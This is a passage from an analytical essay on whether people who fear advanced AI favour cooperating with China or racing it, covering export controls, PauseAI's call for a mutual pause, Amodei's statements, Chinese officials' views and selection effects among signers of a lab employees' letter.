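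Asking China for help while withholding chips from it may also make help less likely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if America also restricts China's access to computing power. The New Indian Express columnist makes a related point using a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two powers. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the other side sprints to catch up. On the columnist's reading, the sprint ends when the country that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. The model is too stylised to settle the question. A country with no hope of catching up has less to gain by sprinting, which is presumably what Amodei is counting on. But Salib's point about permanent second place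 suggests that it would also have less to gain from signing an agreement.

The conflict between AI safety and beating China is milder for people who want only modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that is roughly right, an expert can support both safety testing and beating China without giving up much of either. The conflict remains for Amodei, who wants a slowdown long enough to matter.

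### Stopping whatever China does

PauseAI, which Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme campaign group of its kind, says in its FAQ that it is mainly asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would also have to sign. It doesn't take the position that hawks most often attribute to worried people, that America should halt even if China carries on. Astral Codex Ten adds that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. PauseAI shares a goal with Gao, although it would go further and act sooner.

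Amodei comes close to promising an unconditional halt in one sentence of his November essay. He believes AI can be built safely, but says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't make this depend on China. But the promise doesn't bind other American companies, and it would apply only if he changed his mind about the main premise of his work.

There is a coherent case for the United States to stop developing advanced AI even if China doesn't. Someone who expects the technology to destroy its makers along with everyone else would support an American halt if it would delay the disaster. It might, if Chinese developers depend on American models to keep up, because they would slow down when the Americans stopped. According to KPBS, American agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "distilling" leading American models, which means using a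 model's output to train another. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that distillation is common practice. People who think China could carry on without American models would see little benefit in a halt, unless they object on moral grounds to taking part. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of Americans chose a temporary stop, so the idea may have more support among the public than among experts, though the pollsters didn't specify what China would do.

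### Worried officials in Beijing

Chinese officials also combine fear of AI with suspicion of the United States. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security. According to KPBS, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and use them against China's infrastructure, and he cited the abilities of American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. His worry is that the United States will misuse AI.

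China's Foreign Ministry took a softer line, saying that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering" would disrupt global governance. Chen of Reuters reports that the state newspaper Global Times argued against American policy by saying that shutting China out of innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The Chinese government wants American chips, so these statements are a poor guide to what its officials privately fear. The same caution applies to American politicians who mention Chinese AI when they want money for American AI.

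### Who signs letters and runs companies

These examples show that people who fear AI can want a deal with China, want to stay ahead of China, or want both. They can't show which position is most common, because this section includes only people who have made clear public statements. An equally careful search could find ten worried hawks and ten worried doves whether the two groups were the same size or one was twenty times larger.

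The letter looks more like a survey because so many people signed it, but nobody could sign against it. One version had 1,171 signatures, and by early August Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, put the count at 1,324. That total would leave out an employee who was afraid of AI but thought an international effort would only help China, and one who agreed with the letter but feared annoying their employer. Without knowing who saw the letter and declined to sign, we can't tell how worried people in the industry view cooperation.

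Even the signatures reveal little about the signers' views of China. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Amodei also signed. That same summer, as Willison notes, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America and called for a crackdown on distillation. Gao and Amodei signed the same letter but probably hold quite different views of China.

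A different selection effect applies to company leaders, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build don't usually found AI companies. A worried person who founds one anyway needs a reason, and an obvious one is the belief that someone worse will otherwise build dangerous AI. Suppose 50 of 100 worried researchers believe this, and 40 of them join AI companies but only 10 of the other 50 do. Then 80% of the worried people inside the companies would hold the belief that leads most easily to hawkishness, compared with 50% of all worried researchers. Some of the most alarmed people also leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did before warning in September that AI development was accelerating dangerously.

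Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. A survey of Anthropic's staff would therefore probably find more concern about AI than an industry-wide survey. It might also find more agreement with Amodei on China, since employees knew his views when they applied.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for the race to slow down. Limits on Chinese competitors would also help the company. These commercial interests are a reason to discount Amodei's opinions as evidence of what disinterested experts think, but they don't show that he is insincere. He argued for export controls early in 2025, well before the share sale, and he says Anthropic is the only leading AI company to restrict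 sales of its services to firms under Chinese control, which presumably loses it customers.
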